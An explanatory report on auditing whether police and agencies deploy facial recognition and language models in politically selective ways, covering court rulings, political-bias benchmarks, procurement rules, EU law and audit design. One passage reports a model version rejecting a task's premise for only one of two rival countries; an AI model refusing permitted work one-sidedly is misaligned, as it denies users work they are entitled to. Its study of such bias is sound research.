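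British rulings on facial recognition have focused on whether police rules leave too much to individual officers. In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), Ed Bridges challenged the use of the technology in Cardiff, including outside an arms fair where he was protesting. The Court of Appeal found the force's rules inadequate. They allowed police to put people on a watchlist simply because "intelligence is required" about them, and they gave no criteria for choosing locations. The court also ruled that the force had breached its equality duty by failing to check whether the software was biased by race or sex. Even a perfect test of the software would have corrected only this last failure.

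The Metropolitan Police's later policy settles both questions, and the judges Holgate and Farbey upheld it in *Thompson and Carlo* on 21 April 2026. They asked whether the policy was clear enough to prevent arbitrary decisions, meaning decisions based on whim, malice or personal preference. They accepted that officers could have broad discretion if rules governed how they used it. They did not decide whether any particular deployment was justified, and they ruled more than three weeks before police deployed the cameras near a protest.

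The judges refused to admit Martin Utley's statistical reports. Utley had estimated how much of London the policy covered, not whether police used facial recognition more in one group's areas, so the refusal was not a rejection of statistics about bias. The judges saw no inherent link between the size of the area covered and the policy's lawfulness. They accepted that a policy with a discriminatory effect could be unlawful, but said the claimants had only "faintly asserted" racial discrimination.

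The judges also separated the policy's wording from its application. The claimants pointed out that some watchlists used in different places had the same number of names, which suggested that police had reused them. The judges agreed that this might have happened, but said it concerned how police applied the policy, which was not the subject of the claim. Evidence of politically selective deployment would usually also concern how the policy was applied, so it would need a different kind of case. William Page, writing for the law blog Inforrm, lists discrimination, the reuse of watchlists and the necessity of the technology among the questions the judgment left open.

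Carlo said she and Shaun Thompson planned to appeal, according to Local Government Lawyer's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police live facial recognition policy*, and Big Brother Watch began raising money for the appeal. No appeal ruling had been reported by early December 2026.

### What an auditor may conclude

An auditor's conclusion should go no further than the evidence, and the auditor should decide on the possible wordings before seeing the results.

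| Conclusion | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| 1. The records cannot settle the question | Key records are missing, or there are too few events |
| 2. Use differed between the sides | A complete count of uses and of each side's units |
| 3. Chance is an unlikely explanation | A test chosen in advance and corrected for multiple tests and repeated decisions |
| 4. The stated criterion does not explain the difference | The eligible set, including units where nobody used the system |
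| 5. Deployment was politically selective | Measures of other legitimate reasons, successful placebo tests, and no plausible hidden factor strong enough to explain the result |
| 6. The deployer targeted this side deliberately | Orders, messages, testimony or settings that reveal the purpose |

Statistics can usually support conclusions only up to the fifth, although a pattern as extreme as the one in *Yick Wo* may justify the sixth. Direct evidence can support the sixth without the intermediate steps, as it did in Zhengzhou. Evidence that someone deliberately chose a setting, such as Meta's lower threshold for Palestinian comments, does not always show a political purpose.

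A finding of no disparity needs the same care. If police used cameras at 3 of 12 marches on each side, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would be roughly ±35 percentage points. The auditor should report that interval instead of declaring the police neutral.

The public record on the London marches of May 2026 supports only the second conclusion, which the police effectively announced. To go further, an auditor would need the threat assessments for both marches and for earlier protests, including any protests where officers considered using the cameras and decided against it.

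## Setting up a standing audit of deployment

Police could routinely keep the records missing from the London case, and an independent body could check them every few months. So far, most political testing of AI examines the model rather than how it is deployed.

### What even-handedness tests measure

The usual test gives a language model pairs of requests that differ only in political side, such as requests to defend the Democratic and the Republican approach to healthcare. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a version with 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, mostly from US politics. Anthropic's own Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two answers in each pair were equally helpful. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95%, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 97%, OpenAI's GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026), scores for newer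 models range from 53% for Grok 4.3 to 91% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and extra training raised one model's score from 82% to 98%.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses about 500 questions and grades the answers for five kinds of bias, including one-sided coverage and unjustified refusals. OpenAI also graded a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that less than 0.01% of responses showed signs of political bias. Few of those conversations were about politics, so the rate in political conversations could be much higher.

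Researchers also differ over what a neutral answer is. Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* (2025) argues that true neutrality is impossible, because even a moderate opinion is a political position, and proposes eight ways to approximate it. Stray, Yang and Luo (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, call an answer neutral if people on both sides approve of it. They had 7,434 people rate AI answers and found that high approval from both sides was possible on all 20 issues they tested.

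All these tests measure something like the flag rate in the burden formula, on cases the tester chose, and leave out the exposure rate and the action rate. Suppose an immigration agency uses a language model to look for threats in visa holders' posts, and the model flags 2% of each side's posts. If the agency runs it on 50,000 posts by side A's supporters and 5,000 by side B's, it will get 1,000 flags for side A and 100 for side B, even though the model would pass every test described above.

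Even the flag rate may differ in use, because the deployer can write its own instructions for the model. Anthropic notes that customers who build Claude into their own software don't have to follow the company's standards of even-handedness and can configure the model to reflect their own views.

These tests come closest to measuring selection when they count one-sided refusals. *Poli-Bias* (2026), which tests how models treat rival countries, found that in 22.3% of pairs, one version of the Chinese model Qwen3.5 rejected the premise of a task for only one of the two countries. But refusal counts cover only work the model was given, so they miss the work a selective deployer never gives it.

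### The US rule on neutral models

A July 2025 executive order requires the language models that US federal agencies buy to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". The Office of Management and Budget's memo *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) gives agencies instructions for applying the order. Agencies must ask vendors for documents such as an acceptable use policy and a description of the model, and they may ask for the results of tests with political prompt pairs. The memo applies no matter how an agency deploys the model, but it doesn't require the agency to record whom the model is used on. It isn't binding for national security systems, and it lapses in December 2027 unless the Office extends it.

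Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, objects that the memo lets vendors evaluate themselves and that users' complaints about biased answers mostly go to the vendor. Part of this has since changed for contracts under the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys technology for much of the government. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the agency's new contract clause, in effect since 19 October 2026, drops most of the wording about "unbiased AI principles" but reserves the government's right to test models for bias. Contractors must also report within seven days any change that materially increases bias. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reports that the Pentagon issued its own contract templates the same week.

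These duties fall on the vendor. If an agency began screening only one side's posts, the vendor would have nothing to report because the model would not have changed.

### What a deployment audit needs

The first requirement is a written criterion for deployment, which the deployer files before each period begins. It should be precise enough that two people with the same data would produce the same list of eligible events. "Intelligence of a threat" is not that precise, so a deployer that relies on it should record an assessment for every event on the calendar, including those where it found no threat. Changes to the criterion should take effect only in the next period, and the deployer should log any emergency exception.

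The second is a log of each use and refusal, with reasons, containing the minimum dataset described earlier. The deployer should send entries to the auditor within a day or so, which leaves little time to invent reasons afterwards. The auditor should also compare the log with the system's technical records. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) describes a court-ordered examination of facial recognition in Buenos Aires. The law restricted the system to a list of fugitives, but the examination found queries about more than 15,000 people not on the list.

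The deployer should keep a separate record of changes to thresholds and watchlists, showing the old and new settings, the time, the area affected, who made the change, and why. An auditor could have learned from such a record, rather than from a leak, that Meta had lowered its threshold for Palestinian comments. For watchlists, the deployer should record the reason for adding each person, so that the auditor can check a random sample.

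The auditor must also be independent of the deployer, with a legal right to see the records and publish the findings. Galdon Clavell and Magaard, whose organization Eticas audits algorithms, found fewer than 20 independent evaluations of working AI systems published in the past decade in South and Southeast Asia, Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean. Two of the three full audits Eticas describes from its own work in Latin America never became public. Amnesty International could not complete an audit of a welfare system in the Indian state of Telangana because it was denied access.

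Finally, the auditor needs a schedule of tests, with alarm levels set in advance. Suppose police make 45 deployments a quarter, the London average in 2024, and half of the eligible sites are in side A's areas. If each deployment is a separate decision, the levels might be:

| Deployments in side A's areas (out of 45) | Chance in a quarter if police are neutral | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 16 to 29 | 96% | Publish the figures |
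| At least 30, or at most 15 | 3.6% | Police explain their choices in writing |
| At least 33, or at most 12 | 0.25% | Full inquiry, with access to refused proposals and intelligence |

The third row is a subset of the second. Two alarm levels are useful because repeated testing produces false alarms. Over five years of quarterly tests, a neutral force would have about a 52% chance of reaching the first level at least once, but only a 5% chance of reaching the second. A force that put 70% of its deployments in side A's areas would have about an 85% chance of reaching the second level within a year.

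If police keep returning to the same sites, the auditor has to raise these levels, as with the London figures. A smaller bias could stay below both levels every quarter, so the auditor should also test the combined figures once a year and lower the significance level of each test to allow for the extra yearly tests.

### Choosing some sites at random

An alarm shows that use differs between the sides, but police may reply that side A's sites are more productive. To test that explanation, the auditor needs results from sites that police would otherwise have passed over, and can get them by choosing a small share of the sites at random.

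1. Police list all the eligible sites where a deployment would be lawful and practical, and forecast the number of arrests at each.
2. The auditor draws sites at random, taking equal numbers from each side's areas.
3. Police deploy there at comparable times and for the same number of hours, with the same threshold and the same kind of watchlist as elsewhere.
4. The auditor compares the results between the sides and with the forecasts.

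Suppose police make 200 deployments a year and the auditor chooses 20 of the sites at random. Of the 180 that police choose, 144 are in side A's areas and 36 in side B's. The random deployments produce 31 arrests in side A's areas and 29 in side B's, so the average eligible site is about equally productive on both sides. The most productive sites could still all be in side A's areas, so the auditor also compares the arrests with what police forecast. If police forecast 60 arrests at the random sites in side A's areas and 30 in side B's, they overestimated side A, and probably did so when they chose the other 180 sites too.

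The cost depends on how much better police are at choosing sites than chance:

share of arrests lost = r × (1 − y_random / y_chosen)

Here r is the share of deployments at random sites, and the two values of y are the average numbers of arrests at random and chosen sites. If r is 10%, and police average five arrests at chosen sites and three at random ones, they lose 4% of their arrests. If random sites yielded as many arrests as chosen ones, police would lose no arrests to the lottery and would have little evidence that their own choices added anything.

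After one year, the auditor would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in productivity only if one side's sites yielded at least 2.2 times as many arrests as the other's. After four years, a ratio of about 1.45 would be enough. Both figures hold only if arrests occur independently. If a few sites produce most of the arrests, the auditor will need longer.

Random siting also means scanning people in places that police did not particularly want to scan. A milder version uses the lottery only to choose between sites that police rank as equally good. This should not reduce arrests, but it provides less information about the sites they rank lower. Neither version suits protests, because the prospect of a random scan could keep people from attending. For protests, the auditor could hide the cause of the march from the approving officer, as in the experiment described earlier.

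### What the law required in late 2026

The European Union's AI Act includes several parts of this specification, but many of its duties have not taken effect. According to the National Law Review, a July 2026 amendment postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for law enforcement, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

From then on, public bodies will have to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it, and register it in an EU database. The assessment covers how often they intend to use the system and which groups it is likely to affect, but not how they actually use it. Police, migration and border authorities register in a section that the public cannot see. Facial recognition logs must include when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what it matched and who checked the matches. The required fields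 don't include where the system was used or the match threshold.

The act's rules on live facial recognition by police are stricter and have applied since February 2025. Except in emergencies, police need permission from a court or an independent authority for each use, and they must notify regulators each time. Regulators could therefore count the uses, but the public gets only aggregated annual reports.

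The Digital Services Act gives researchers approved by a national regulator a right to request internal data from the largest platforms. The detailed rules took effect in October 2025. Requests can cover moderation systems and archives of removed posts, so outsiders might be able to learn the thresholds those systems use. But the research has to concern risks within the EU, such as effects on elections, so a study of moderation in Gaza might not qualify. A platform can also ask the regulator to amend a request that would expose trade secrets.

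US federal agencies must publish annual inventories of how they use AI. Hickok reports that the inventories listed 2,133 uses at the beginning of 2025, not counting the military and intelligence agencies, and that the combined inventory for the following year was still incomplete in March 2026. Each entry describes a type of use, so an agency could list a facial recognition system once and use it at any number of rallies.

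Some local laws come closer to requiring a record of where police use a technology. Oakland, California, requires annual reports that break down the use of each surveillance technology by police area, where applicable. New York City's law requires police to publish a policy for each technology, but not a list of where they used it. For licence-plate readers, California has required agencies since 2016 to record who searched, when, for which plate and for what purpose. These records are similar to Flock's logs and have the same main weakness, which is that officers write the purpose themselves.

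| Law | Place of each use | Refusals | Changes to settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027) | No | No | Only the database searched |
| AI Act, live facial recognition by police | Regulators only | Held by the court or authority | No |
| Digital Services Act, researchers' access | On request | On request | On request |
| US federal inventories | No | No | No |
| Oakland's surveillance ordinance | By police area | No | No |
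| California's licence-plate law | No | No | No |

The UK is still planning its legislation on police facial recognition. The Home Office consulted on proposals, including a new regulator, between December 2025 and February 2026. London's register already lists the location of each deployment, which is more than most of the laws in the table require, but it is based on police policy, which the force can change. A statute could require every force to keep such a register and to include the sites that were eligible for deployment and the proposals that were refused.

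### Secrecy and political data

The auditor can see the full log while the public sees only places and totals, after a delay, since police can reasonably object that publishing the details would reveal their methods and informants. To show that it has not rewritten the log before release, the deployer can publish a daily digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the log's contents that would change if even one entry were altered. The code reveals nothing about operations. It also doesn't prevent officers from entering a false reason in the first place.

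A more serious objection is that an audit of political bias could create a list of people's politics that a repressive government would want. Audits of places and events need only public information, but an audit of individual accounts or people may require estimating each person's politics, and anyone who obtained those estimates could misuse them.

EU law now allows some processing of this kind. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amendment that also postponed the high-risk rules, recognizes that bias can result from deployers' actions as well as from how providers build a system. The new *Article 4a* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) lets deployers process sensitive data, including political opinions, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct certain harmful biases. They must first establish that other data would not be enough, and must delete the sensitive data afterwards.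 The provision does not oblige anyone to look for bias.

It also prohibits other parties from accessing the data, which protects the people in the file but could shut out an independent auditor. The auditor could instead write the analysis and have the deployer run it and release only totals for large groups. The auditor would then have to trust the deployer's data, so it should first plant test records with known answers and check that the totals change as expected.

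### Deployers that learn to pass

Any fixed test is open to evasion. Suppose the auditor compares only the number of deployments. Police could scan 2,000 people at each of 20 side A rallies, then 100 people on each of 20 quiet streets in side B's areas. The deployment counts would match, but police would have scanned 40,000 people at side A's rallies and only 2,000 in side B's areas. Counting the people scanned as well as the deployments would expose this.

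A deployer could also rewrite the criterion so that mostly side A's areas qualify, or switch to drones or another tool that the audit doesn't cover. The auditor should compare the eligible set before and after every change to the criterion, and audit all tools that serve the same purpose. Publishing the main tests but keeping some spot checks secret also helps. Some evasion will still succeed. But a deployer that has to use half its deployments on the other side to avoid an alarm has fewer left for its target, so the test limits the harm even if the deployer's motives haven't changed.

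### What developers can require of their customers

Developers often say they cannot police their customers, and the claim has some merit when the customer is a government. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* describes an order in early 2026 for all US federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The order followed a dispute in which the Pentagon reportedly demanded the right to use the company's model for "all lawful purposes". A licence that broad would permit any politically selective deployment that is legal.

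The GSA's June draft pulled back from a similar demand in an earlier version, which would have let the government use a contractor's system for "any lawful Government purpose", according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). But the final clause overrides any conflicting terms of service, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. A developer that wants to restrict selective use by an agency should therefore negotiate that restriction in the contract itself, because a general usage policy may not hold.

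The developer's contract with a customer could require the customer to file a written criterion, keep a log of refusals and accept an outside audit. The developer would only have to check that the records existed, without judging whether any particular use was political. It could suspend the service if the records were missing.

Developers can also build the record-keeping into the product. A facial recognition system could require the operator to enter a place, a reason and an approval code before it starts, and could automatically save the threshold and the version of the watchlist. The customer should not be able to edit these entries. Flock's network shows that a developer can collect such records across thousands of agencies and later remove the most useful fields, so the contract should specify which fields the developer must keep.

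When a language model runs on the developer's servers, access logs record which customer used it, when and how much. If an agency's use tripled in the month before an election, the developer could ask why, or alert an auditor if the contract allowed it. These logs may be sensitive. The GSA clause defines "Government Usage Context" as records that reveal how the government works or support inferences about its nonpublic activities, which could easily include a log of whom an agency was screening. A public contract should therefore name the auditor as entitled to see the logs.

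None of this works for a model that customers download and run on their own computers. The developer then has no access logs, so an auditor has to rely on the deployer's records.
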